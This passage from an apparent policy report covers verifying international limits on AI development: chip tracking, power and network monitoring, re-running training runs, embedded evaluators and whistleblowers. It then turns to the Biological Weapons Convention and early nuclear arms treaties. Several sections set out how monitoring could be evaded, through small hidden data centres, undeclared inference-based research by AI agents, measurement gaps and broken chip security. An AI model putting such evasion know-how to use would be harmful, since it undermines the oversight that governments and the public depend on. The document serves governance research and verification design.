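A mild limit has one advantage over a halt, in that a government gains less by breaking it. A government that secretly skipped a single 60-day wait would gain two months, while one that secretly kept going during a halt might gain a decisive lead. In the earlier calculation, if the gain from cheating falls from 10 to 2 and the punishment stays at 5, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating falls from 0.67 to 0.29. The gain would grow with each skipped wait, so this helps only if the other side finds out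 within a generation or two of AI systems.

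## Checking what happens inside data centres and laboratories

To check a limit on AI development, inspectors have to find the chips, learn what the chips are computing, and learn what the researchers are doing. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) laid the groundwork by proposing to track AI chips from the factory onwards and re-run parts of the training that developers declare. Researchers have since added many other methods.

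| Method | What inspectors need | What it can show | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and factory records | Chipmakers' and buyers' books | Who owns how many chips | Usable now | Chips already sold or smuggled |
| Satellite and power data | Images, and help from electricity companies | Where large data centres are | Usable now for large sites | Small or disguised sites |
| On-site inspection | The host government's consent | Whether declared chips are where they should be | Usable now, as in older treaties | Reveals little about what the chips compute |
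| Chip-based reporting | Secure functions inside the chip | Which code and data the chip used | Partly built | Attackers have broken similar functions |
| Network monitoring | Devices on the data centre's cables | Whether traffic matches the declared work | Designs and prototypes | Encrypted traffic |
| Re-running samples | The developer's code and data, and trusted chips | Whether a declaration is true | Small pilots | Work that nobody declared |
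| Embedded evaluators | Access like an employee's | How a developer uses its own models | Begun at Anthropic | The company controls the access |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | People who are free to talk | Secret projects | Usable now | Fear, and very small teams |

### How many chips a forbidden training run needs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. A chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40 percent of that peak, performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. A run at the cap would therefore take about 29,000 chip-days, or 29 days for a developer with 1,000 chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips draw about one megawatt. Even if cooling doubled that, the site would use no more power than many ordinary businesses.

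A cheater willing to take a year needs far fewer chips. The next table shows how many would reach a given cap in that time, assuming the same speed and one kilowatt per chip.

| Cap (FLOP) | Chips needed | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 80 | 0.08 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ | 800 | 0.8 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ | 8,000 | 8 megawatts |
| 10²⁷ | 80,000 | 80 megawatts |

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements, four of which cap the compute used to train a model: one at 10²⁴ operations, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. Breaking the highest cap within a year would take a very large data centre, which is hard to hide. But that cap is about 16 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, so it would restrict only models well beyond GPT-5. A cap just low enough to have stopped GPT-5 could be broken in a year with about 5,000 chips drawing five megawatts, half the power of the smallest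 data centres that analysts can reliably find in satellite images. Enforcing any cap that affects current frontier models therefore depends on knowing where the chips are.

### Finding the chips

New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and that governments could halt production if tracking failed. Chinese factories are the exception, since TSMC's records don't cover chips made for Huawei in China. Inspectors would have to work inside those factories or accept Beijing's figures.

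Chips that companies have already bought are harder to find. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them, and attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest but would still leave about a million unaccounted for, enough for a thousand clusters of the size in the example. Epoch AI has located the buildings that house only about 15 percent of the chips, although it looked just for large sites.

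Analysts recognise a data centre from above mainly by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about ten megawatts of heat and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on such a small building. With 1,000 chips, the chillers look like those on a hospital or a supermarket. A hundred chips fit into a twelve-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Joshua Clymer's software for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above ten megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four sites are too few to establish the detection limit precisely, and Koopmanschap and Barten admit that intelligence agencies may do better than public research.

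Electricity records have the same weakness. A steady load of ten megawatts could be a data centre, a cryptocurrency mine or a paper mill, and millions of ordinary businesses draw a hundred kilowatts. All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if a government were, inspectors could not rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though concealing the larger number would be difficult.

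If inspectors tracked all new chips, they would only have to find the existing ones once, when the agreement began. They would have to rely on governments to declare most of these. China would have to declare the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers brought in, and it is unlikely to do this unless the United States promises not to punish the buyers or demand the chips back.

### Learning what the chips compute

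Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the problem into four claims that a government would have to prove:

1. It has no large hidden clusters.
2. It has declared every large job on its known chips.
3. Those declarations are true.
4. The declared work follows the rules.

A cheater will target the claim that inspectors check least well, so a system is only about as good as its weakest check. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: functions inside the chips, devices on the network, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They believe that each layer could eventually cover all four claims by itself, so the system could still work if one failed. But they consider only work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand of the chips in the example would perform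 about 4 × 10²⁴ operations in 60 days, so a cap of 10²⁴ is below the scale for which Baker and colleagues designed their methods.

Power measurements can help distinguish training, which creates or changes a model, from inference, which runs a finished one, for example to answer a customer. In most large training runs, the chips work in step, so their power use rises and falls together. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a meter outside the chips can detect such training even when an operator hides it among declared inference. When the hidden run is long, the test catches most attempts within a day. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) apply similar ideas to individual chips. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari,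 2026) uses measurements that the chips already take and tests its method against operators who try to evade detection. These methods could support a ban on training at a particular site, but they could not show whether permitted training followed the rules.

**Compute accounting.** Inspectors can also estimate the total work the chips did and compare it with the declared jobs. Suppose inspectors watch a data centre with 10,000 of the chips in the example for 30 days, or 300,000 chip-days. If their readings leave them unsure about 10 percent of that, the operator could use 30,000 chip-days for undeclared work, which is enough for the forbidden run. The 10 percent is invented, but Baker and colleagues also expect that a small share of the work could go undetected because of measurement error. Putting a sensor on every chip would reduce the error but require making and installing millions of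 sensors.

Inspectors can check a declared training run by repeating parts of it. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training. Inspectors can pick a stretch between two saves at random, repeat it on chips they trust, and see whether they get roughly the same result. Checking 300 random stretches would very probably expose a developer that had falsified 1 percent of them. Re-running cannot reveal a job that the developer never declared, so inspectors would have to combine it with compute accounting. They would also need further tests to detect data that a cheater had designed to pass the re-run.

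The hardware firm Amodo is building a pilot of this method on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips, as it describes in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*.

Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site with H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes its results, including the failures. This is Amodo's own account, and a rack is a very small part of a data centre. Still, Lucid's results are more informative than a company's demonstration of its own product, because outsiders are attacking the checks.

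**Network monitoring.** Large jobs need many chips that exchange data, so inspectors could attach recording devices to the cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a device that makes a time-stamped cryptographic fingerprint of all data entering and leaving a data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared jobs account for that traffic. The design is schematic, and it would not establish whether the declared work is allowed. Baker and colleagues also consider recording traffic between individual chips, which would reveal more but require manufacturers to redesign some of the surrounding hardware. Inspectors learn little from encrypted traffic unless the operator shares the key.

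**Chip-based reporting.** A chip can be designed to start only with approved system software and to sign a record of the code and data it used. Baker and colleagues think this could give inspectors the fullest view of a chip's work, because they would not have to infer it from outside. But they doubt that current chips are secure enough. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of related security features, and in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high certification. A government with physical control of the chips could try much harder. If four million H100s turned out to have flawed security, replacing them would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each.

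### Confirming a claim without seeing the secrets

Developers will not hand a rival government their model weights or training code. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose a way to check the rules without doing so. If a Chinese company had to prove something about a training run to the United States, it would work roughly like this:

1. While the chips work, trusted chip functions or network devices produce cryptographic fingerprints of the code, data and weights.
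2. The company loads the real files into a neutral data centre that both governments have built and guard together.
3. Software there confirms that the files match the earlier fingerprints.
4. The software runs the American tests on the files.
5. Only a short answer leaves the building, such as pass or fail.

An answer that short reveals almost nothing about how the AI model works. It comes close to the ideal case in Coe and Vaynman's model, where monitoring reveals only whether a state complies. Britain's AI Security Institute has used related chip features to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, but those partners had no reason to attack each other's equipment.

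*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that such tools could make AI rules credible without forcing governments or companies to expose their secrets. This works only if both sides trust the hardware. Beijing would worry that an American device in a Chinese data centre might copy secrets or shut the chips down on command, while Washington would worry that a Huawei chip might detect a test and report a false result. Harack and colleagues note that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

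Simpler devices, such as power meters and network recorders, would help. They do not need the most advanced chips, so the two countries could agree on a published design, make the devices together in an older factory, and take some apart at random. For a shared computer room, Baker and colleagues propose that the inspecting side supply and guard the computers, while the inspected side control everything that leaves the room, search people on their way out and block radio signals.

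Even then, Chinese work would be awkward to re-run. The obvious method is to repeat a Huawei chip's job on another Huawei chip, but the Americans would not trust the second chip either. Inspectors could imitate the chip in software, but one expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that imitating an AI chip this way costs about 10,000 times as much as running the job on the real one. The company could instead convert its code to run on American chips, and inspectors would accept approximate matches.

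### Why a cap on training misses self-improvement

*Beyond Training* (2026) points out that existing compute rules, including the thresholds in the European Union's AI Act, apply to the compute used for training. Developers can also improve a finished model's results by using more compute to run it (inference), letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. Recursive self-improvement relies heavily on inference.

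A company might have 5,000 AI agents that read papers, write code, start experiments and interpret the results. Running the agents is inference, so their power readings would look like those of a chatbot answering customers. The experiments involve training, but they can be very small. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the algorithmic innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3. Developing about half of them took fewer than eight H100s, or around 10²¹ FLOP. Eight of the chips in the example would finish that much work in less than four days. That amount of compute is a thousandth of the cap in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft and a tenth of the level at which the draft starts to monitor training. The agents could run hundreds of such experiments without any one of them reaching either threshold.

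*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training and inference may become unreliable as the two grow more alike. A power meter that can distinguish them today might not be able to in a few years.

Inspectors could still look for the results of secret research in large training runs. Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a big model, and researchers have found that the benefit of several important innovations depends on the scale of training. Someone who has secretly discovered a better method will therefore want to try it on a large cluster. Scher suggests that inspectors, or software acting for them, review the code of training runs on monitored chips for methods that nobody has used before. This would make the results of secret research harder to use, though it would not stop the research itself.

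To catch the agents at work, inspectors would have to know what the agents were saying and doing. AI companies already run software that scans their models' inputs and outputs for forbidden uses. Scher thinks it would be fairly easy to add AI research to those uses, but very hard to prove to a foreign inspector that the scan covers every relevant chip. The scan would also include customers' private work, because the agents and the customers use the same chips.

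A waiting period before a new model can help build the next one requires less intrusion. Inspectors could take a fingerprint of the model when its training ended, then check that the company's research chips ran only older models until the wait was over. One of the claims Amodo hopes to make provable is similar, that the model a company uses for its own research is a particular one that has passed agreed tests. Governments would still have to decide how much a developer may alter an old model before it counts as new. Because inference needs few chips, a hidden site could also run the new model early if someone was willing to move a copy there.

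### Learning what the researchers do

Amodei calls placing evaluators inside AI companies the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. The evaluators would check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. He compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Scher cites another precedent, the American nuclear regulator, which has kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978.

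Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, the news agency ANI reported. Both promises are voluntary. Unlike nuclear inspectors, who have legal authority, AI evaluators see only what the company agrees to show them and may publish even less, as METR found at Anthropic. Participants in a September discussion on ChinaTalk brought up "METR's monopoly on trust" and doubted that any such arrangement would survive without legislation.

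An agreement with China would need different evaluators, because Beijing would not rely on an American non-profit to certify American companies, and Washington would not rely on evaluators chosen by the Chinese government. Baker and colleagues mention a compromise for interviews, in which a national verification office hires citizens of third countries to conduct them. The same arrangement could work for evaluators if companies were willing to admit them.

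Scher lists 28 methods. For companies that have declared themselves, he favours automatic checks, such as AI software that reviews all research code and reports only suspected violations. Inspectors would have to check that nobody had tricked the software or skipped the review. For secret projects, he expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective. A whistleblower programme could copy the American financial regulator, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. It could also offer asylum to informants and their families.

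Whistleblowing is most likely to expose a violation that requires many people. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 to Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94 percent. With a hand-picked team of 20, it would be 18 percent. A secret project that left most of its research to AI could keep its team that small.

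Interviews are cheap, and the Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors question staff at the sites they visit. Researchers disagree about whether to develop better lie detectors for these interviews. Scher includes research on lie detection in his list but concedes that scientists have not shown polygraphs to be reliable. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing the technology because governments could abuse it.

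### How long the tools would take to build

Harack and colleagues conclude that governments could not have verified compliance with rules on what data centres compute if they had adopted them in July 2025, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Devices outside the chips might take only several months of focused work to design, build and install, while new functions inside the chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to design them and operators would then have to replace a large share of their chips.

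Baker and colleagues are more cautious about devices outside the chips. They list unsolved problems in interpreting the readings and warn that, until researchers make substantial progress, a government under inspection could probably get round the technical layers. They have more faith in people. Harack and colleagues consider people too unreliable, and too great a security risk, for an agreement to depend on them alone. The two studies are not fully independent, because Miles Brundage contributed to both.

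Neither has a good answer to small hidden sites. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres, so an agreement would have to cover small sites too. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors cannot find such sites. Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult problem.

Funding has been tiny. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one of the main families of devices, and another $2 million to $10 million that funders expected to give for related hardware in 2025. Even the highest total, about $14 million, would buy fewer than 500 H100 chips at $30,000 each. More money would speed up the prototypes, but the largest cost would come later, from equipping or replacing millions of chips.

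*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives a reason to start building monitoring tools early. In Gan's model, the leading countries pause while the world's compute keeps growing, so a country that cheats needs less and less time to reach the frontier where the others stopped. Eventually the others have so little time to respond that no affordable amount of monitoring deters cheating. In one example, cooperation can last until month 18.9. That figure depends on the numbers Gan chose, but if it is even roughly right, governments that signed first and then spent five years building the tools would finish long after their agreement had failed.

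### Where people cannot safely speak out

Whistleblowing and interviews would be much less effective in China, where researchers take a greater risk by speaking out. Scher suggests that a researcher's home country could oversee interviews to prevent misconduct by the inspectors, but in an authoritarian state the official overseeing the interview could intimidate the researcher. Baker and colleagues propose regular private meetings between employees and inspectors, so that attending one would not identify anyone as an informant. This might help at a large company whose staff already travel and change jobs, but it would hardly help at a closed military site.

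Some methods do not depend on anyone speaking freely. American and allied governments can read satellite images and the sales records of foreign chipmakers without Beijing's permission. Spies and intercepted messages may reveal a hidden project, but a government that relies on them often cannot show its evidence without exposing the source. Power meters, network recorders and the neutral data centre would work as well in China as anywhere else if Beijing let inspectors install and maintain them.

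Methods that intrude on researchers carry an extra danger in authoritarian states. Software that records everything on a scientist's computer, or scans all code and messages for forbidden topics, would be useful to police as well as inspectors. Scher warns that governments could misuse several of his methods for political repression. Negotiators should therefore prefer checks on machines to checks on people, and allow any system to report only on a few questions about compliance.

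The United States would therefore have to check its more secretive rival mostly with equipment that is still being piloted. Until that equipment is ready, the two governments can check the number and size of each other's large data centres and test the models that each side releases, but they cannot check what the other side's AI systems are doing to build the next ones.

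## The Biological Weapons Convention, a ban without inspections

Governments have already banned one class of weapons without any means of checking each other. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It has 189 member countries (Prior, 2026), including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Figures in Guthrie's (2025) meeting reports imply a budget of only about $2 million a year.

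### What the convention forbids

Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. They also give up the equipment for delivering them. Article III forbids them to help others obtain such weapons, and Article IV requires each government to prevent banned activity on its territory.

Under this wording, whether an agent is legal depends on its purpose, a test that lawyers call the general-purpose criterion. A laboratory may legally keep a flask of anthrax bacteria to test vaccines, but not to fill bombs. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that the criterion keeps the ban up to date because it covers pathogens not yet discovered. But an inspector who found the flask would have to work out what its owner wanted it for.

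Counting doesn't help much either. Nuclear inspectors compare the material that enters a plant with the material that leaves, and a missing kilogram of uranium is evidence. But living organisms reproduce and die, as Guthrie points out. A bacterium that divides every 30 minutes has about a million descendants after ten hours, so a laboratory could destroy its stock before a visit and regrow it afterwards from a hidden vial.

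The negotiators also had political reasons for leaving out inspections. President Nixon had given up American biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for a treaty, and the United States still had its nuclear arsenal, so Soviet cheating seemed a tolerable risk. The Soviet Union would not have let inspectors in anyway. Under the treaty, a member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where Russia now holds the Soviet Union's veto.

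### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union sponsored the convention with the United States and Britain, then expanded its own weapons programme after signing. In the early 1970s its leaders created Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation for drugs and vaccines. Biopreparat's scientists secretly developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. Kanatjan Alibekov, its deputy head, later estimated its staff at about 30,000. His superiors had told him that the Americans were secretly doing the same, which was false.

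On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and the KGB took away the hospital records. American intelligence suspected a leak, but no outsider could investigate. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who studied the case during the 1980s, found the Soviet explanation plausible. He reached the city in 1992. His team worked out where the victims had been on the day of the leak and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Livestock had died in villages farther along the same line.

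By then insiders had revealed much more. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989, and Alibekov left for the United States in 1992. Mikhail Gorbachev's government denied everything when Britain and the United States raised the matter. Boris Yeltsin admitted in early 1992 that the programme existed, banned it in April, and said in May that the military had caused the deaths in Sverdlovsk.

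That September Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit each other's biological sites, starting with civilian ones. Western teams went to former Biopreparat plants, and Russian teams went to American and British sites, including some that had belonged to the drug company Pfizer. The three governments never agreed on terms for visiting military laboratories, because Russia wanted matching access to Western ones. The visits gradually stopped in the mid-1990s, and the Russian military laboratories stayed closed to Western teams.

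### What inspectors would have found

The best evidence comes from a visit that British and American experts made to four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991, a year before Yeltsin's admission. They saw equipment too large for the stated research and a test chamber marked by explosions. At Vector, an institute in Siberia, a researcher mentioned work on smallpox that officials then denied. The experts found no weapons, and their hosts had a civilian explanation for nearly everything, but the British and American governments both concluded that the programme was offensive.

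Regular inspections in the 1970s and 1980s would therefore probably have produced strong suspicion but no proof. That estimate is generous, because the 1991 visitors knew where to go and what to ask largely thanks to Pasechnik. But a programme with tens of thousands of staff would have had to prepare many people and buildings for each visit, and inspectors would have found its innocent explanations less convincing as they saw more oversized plants.

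Iraq is a harder case because it hid its biological weapons programme for four years after the 1991 Gulf War, even though UN inspectors there had far wider powers than any treaty grants. The inspectors made progress through suppliers' records, which showed that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could need. Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had made biological agents, but admitted putting them into weapons only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in August.

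A small programme would be even harder to find. To test whether one would be detected, a Pentagon team bought ordinary commercial equipment around 2000 and built a plant in the Nevada desert that could have produced anthrax. The plant made only a harmless relative of anthrax, and it apparently went undetected.

### The protocol the United States rejected

The convention's members had started to consider inspections in the early 1990s. A group of government experts identified 21 possible measures in 1993 and concluded that some of them would strengthen the convention. Guthrie writes that nobody has examined the scientific side so thoroughly since. Negotiators then spent six years on a binding protocol, and by the spring of 2001 their chairman had a complete draft, with four main provisions:

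- Governments would declare their biodefence programmes, their highest-security laboratories, and certain vaccine plants and other facilities.
- Inspectors from a new international organisation would visit declared sites chosen at random, to check that the declarations were accurate.
- A member that doubted another's declaration could ask for an explanation and, if that did not help, a visit.
- A member could request a short-notice investigation of a suspected attack or a suspicious facility. For a facility, a majority of the organisation's executive council would have to agree.

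The United States rejected the draft on 25 July 2001. It argued that inspectors would miss cheating, because a government would not declare a weapons site and could clean up a dual-use one before a visit. A clean report might then create false confidence. American officials also feared that visits would expose secrets. Visitors to a drug company might learn about a valuable strain or process, and visitors to a biodefence laboratory might learn which attacks the country could not yet stop. The United States had more of both kinds of secret than any other country, and its drug companies had disliked the Russian visits.

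Supporters of the protocol replied that hosts could cover sensitive equipment and control where visitors went. Britain had tried this in trial inspections and found that visitors could learn something useful without seeing commercial secrets. Supporters also said the protocol was meant to make cheating harder, not to prove innocence. Some resented that the United States called the inspections weak after its own negotiators had worked hard to weaken them.

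The two American objections are hard to satisfy together because inspections that are better at catching cheats also expose more secrets, which is the trade-off in Coe and Vaynman's model. In this case, the government that refused was an open democracy. It also had specific secrets to protect. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed the Nevada plant and other secret biodefence projects, which other governments could easily have mistaken for weapons work.

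I think the American case was sound on small hidden programmes but weak on large ones. Random visits would not have found a plant like the one in Nevada, but they would have made something the size of Biopreparat much harder to hide. Other governments also had reservations. Guthrie quotes Frederico Meyer, a Brazilian diplomat who attended the last stage of the talks, as recalling wide differences on fundamental issues. But the negotiators worked by consensus, so the American refusal was enough to stop the talks.

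### Four years of talks about talks

Members returned to verification in December 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the convention. The group, which Meyer now chairs, had 60 working days over four years, and any member could block its report. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that the great majority of delegations broadly supported the draft and that two, Iran and Russia, objected.

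Russia's objections have mostly concerned procedure. In December 2024 it blocked a plan for a special conference that would have approved parts of the package early. It has also prevented any substantive discussion at the convention's annual meetings since 2022 by disputing how observers may take part, and the December 2025 meeting opened and closed on the same day. Russia spoke more often than anyone else during that month's negotiations, and Guthrie could not tell whether it wanted a better text or was trying to use up the time.

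Iran's complaint has more substance. Article X of the convention promises cooperation in peaceful biology, and Iran, like several other importing countries, objects to sanctions and export controls that deny it equipment. It wants this issue to carry as much weight as verification. Exporting countries insist on deciding for themselves what to sell. Iran used the consensus rule to weaken the results of the last two review conferences, where members meet about every five years to make their main decisions.

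The United States has also created difficulties. According to CBW Events, it questioned wording on "legally binding" verification, and in February it proposed that future talks on verification cover only Articles I and II, the promises not to have biological weapons and to destroy existing ones. Many delegations wanted a wider scope. The United States also tried to delete a reference to the Tianjin guidelines, a code of conduct for scientists that China promotes and the United States had supported in 2022.

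China, by contrast, called in a November 2025 policy paper for a binding protocol with effective verification. China risks little by calling for a protocol while other countries are blocking one, but American negotiators could hold it to that position when they ask for checks on AI.

Delegates had agreed on about half of the draft in December 2025, on about 75 percent, at least informally, by the end of February's session, and on 93.5 percent by late August. They are further from success than these figures suggest, because every agreed paragraph lapses if the whole report fails, and the remaining disputes include sanctions, the consensus rule and the powers of the annual meeting. The UN's *Session Program* lists the tenth session, the last under the group's mandate, for 7 to 11 December 2026. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that Leonardo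 Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates are already wondering whether to work instead through the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons but not their possession.

Even if adopted in full, the draft would not create inspections. It would set up a committee of up to 25 scientific experts, a body to organise cooperation in biology, and another working group to discuss verification for perhaps 20 days a year. The 2027 review conference would have to approve all this. Delegates in Guthrie's account thought that even if members began negotiating a legal instrument now, the resulting organisation would be a decade or more away.

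### Trump's proposal to verify the ban with AI

On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This surprised specialists because the United States had resisted verification since 2001. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) urged members to spend less time analysing the details and more time using the political opening.

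The idea came with few details. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, by an observer who has attended the convention's meetings for 29 years, notes that Trump gave the subject less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech and that no government paper followed. The administration explained the idea in public on 15 December, at a lunchtime event in Geneva. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could help governments fill in their annual declarations, flag worrying research, watch supply chains, spot outbreaks early and screen DNA orders. He discussed verification only in his last paragraph, and did not mention AI there.

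Those uses are sensible, but none of them would let an inspector determine whether a government was hiding a weapons laboratory. AI might detect odd patterns in scientific papers or equipment purchases, much as the UN inspectors in Iraq noticed the nutrients. But a secret programme publishes nothing, and without further evidence AI can't determine the purpose of a legal flask of anthrax any better than a person can. Guthrie adds that countries would be wary of a shared system if nobody could see how it reached its conclusions, and that training it on classified information might leak secrets.

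Little seems to have come of the proposal in 2026. When the working group met in August, the only paper submitted by the opening day was Iran's, on attacks against medical and biological facilities. The White House is also short of people to develop the idea. UNN's *Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons*, citing a *Washington Post* report, says that the White House had about 30 biosecurity specialists at the end of Joe Biden's presidency and now relies on a handful, some of whom work part-time or lack access to classified information.

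### Whom the United States accuses

The biological weapons chapter of the US State Department's (2025) report on other countries' compliance has separate entries on China, North Korea, Iran and Russia, with the strongest accusations against Russia and North Korea. The Washington Times (2025) summarises the findings on China, including the claim that its military was using AI in research with possible weapons applications.

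| Government | American allegation | Its reply |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Has an offensive programme | Denies it, and accuses the United States of developing weapons in Ukraine |
| North Korea | Has an offensive programme | Denies it |
| China | Its military does biological and toxin research with possible weapons uses, partly with AI | Denies it, says it is committed to the convention and wants binding verification |
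| Iran | Does research that raises doubts about its compliance | Denies seeking biological weapons |

These are allegations, and the evidence behind them is mostly secret. American officials were right to suspect the Soviet Union, but in 2003 they told the Security Council about mobile Iraqi weapons laboratories that did not exist. Under George W. Bush, the State Department also made allegations against Cuba and Syria, according to the Arms Control Association, and a senior official conceded that verifying compliance was a "real challenge".

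Russia's counter-accusation shows how little the convention can do to settle such disputes. In 2022 Russia became the first member to take a formal complaint to the Security Council, alleging American weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. Only China voted with Russia for an investigation, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and the other ten Council members abstained. *U.S. Withdraws from Nonproliferation Center in Ukraine* (Koblentz, 2026) calls Russia's similar charges against an international science centre in Kyiv unfounded. But the convention has no inspectors who could have visited the laboratories and reported what was there.

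### How much the ban has achieved

Authoritarian governments joined the convention readily, partly because nobody could check whether they complied, and the Soviet Union then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. But no government today openly claims to have biological weapons or defends having them. CBW Events calls it a real success that these weapons spread less widely than many people had feared, and credits the convention with much of that success.

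Another explanation is that the weapons are not very useful. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, argues that they are easy to make but unpredictable, and may infect the attacker's own side. We cannot separate these explanations using the historical record, because governments have had both reasons at once. The ban's record is therefore encouraging for an AI rule against something most governments do not want, but it offers almost no support for an unverified limit on recursive self-improvement, because governments want that capability very much.

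The taboo also makes biological weapons less valuable to governments that cheat, because a government hiding its weapons cannot openly threaten anyone with them or train ordinary troops to use them. This did not stop the Soviet Union from secretly building them.

### Adding a clause on AI

The convention already covers weapons that a government develops with AI, and it also covers private developers. Guthrie notes that its obligations apply to all activity inside a member country, whoever owns or runs it, and survive a change of government. A government that knowingly let a company's model guide people through making a pathogen would arguably be violating Article IV.

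The convention lacks a standard for judging AI models. Its general-purpose criterion cannot supply one, because a general-purpose model has no single purpose to judge. A clause on AI would need a danger threshold like CB-1 or CB-2. Such thresholds quickly become outdated, so the clause should state the duty in general terms and let experts set and revise the threshold. The scientific committee in the working group's draft could do this if members ever create it.

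Members could add a clause by amending the convention. An amendment takes effect once a majority of members (95 of 189) accept it, but it binds only the countries that accept. That would probably take years, and a separate protocol would probably take longer. A review conference could more quickly declare that Article IV covers AI models, but this would need consensus, and the conference after the one in 2027 is not due until 2032. If each of 189 governments had an independent 1 percent chance of objecting, the chance that none did would be only 15 percent, compared with 98 percent for two governments. Real objections are not independent, and Russia and Iran have been much more likely than 1 percent to object, but consensus is still much harder to reach among 189 governments than between two.

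Lewis draws the same conclusion about numbers and thinks the United Nations is the wrong place to start. He also warns that China might join negotiations mainly to slow American progress. That is a serious worry for limits on AI research in general, but a minor one for a clause on bioweapons.

Washington and Beijing could therefore adopt the clause themselves, present it as a way of carrying out Article IV, and invite the 2027 conference to endorse it. Their agreement would stand even if another member blocked the endorsement. They could also propose adding a question about AI safeguards to the annual forms in which members report on their biological activities. By 9 December 2025 the convention's staff had received a record 117 forms for the year, but more than a third of members had not submitted one.

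## Nuclear and chemical treaties between hostile states

Unlike the biological convention, the main nuclear and chemical treaties gave governments ways to check each other's compliance. Governments used satellites, visits to missile bases, measurements of nuclear material and inspections of chemical plants. Proposals for checking AI include versions of all these methods.

### Counting launchers from space

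The United States and the Soviet Union began the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks in 1969. Amodei uses these talks as his model for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement (RSI). The negotiators spent most of the first two years deciding which weapons to cover. In May 1972 they finished a treaty limiting missile defences and a five-year deal on offensive missiles, the *Interim Agreement* (1972).

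The deal stopped both countries from starting new fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles. It also capped launchers on submarines at 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union. Each side checked the other's compliance with its own satellites and other sensors, known as "national technical means", and promised not to interfere with the other side's sensors or deliberately hide launchers from them. There were no on-site inspections, which suited the secretive Soviet government.

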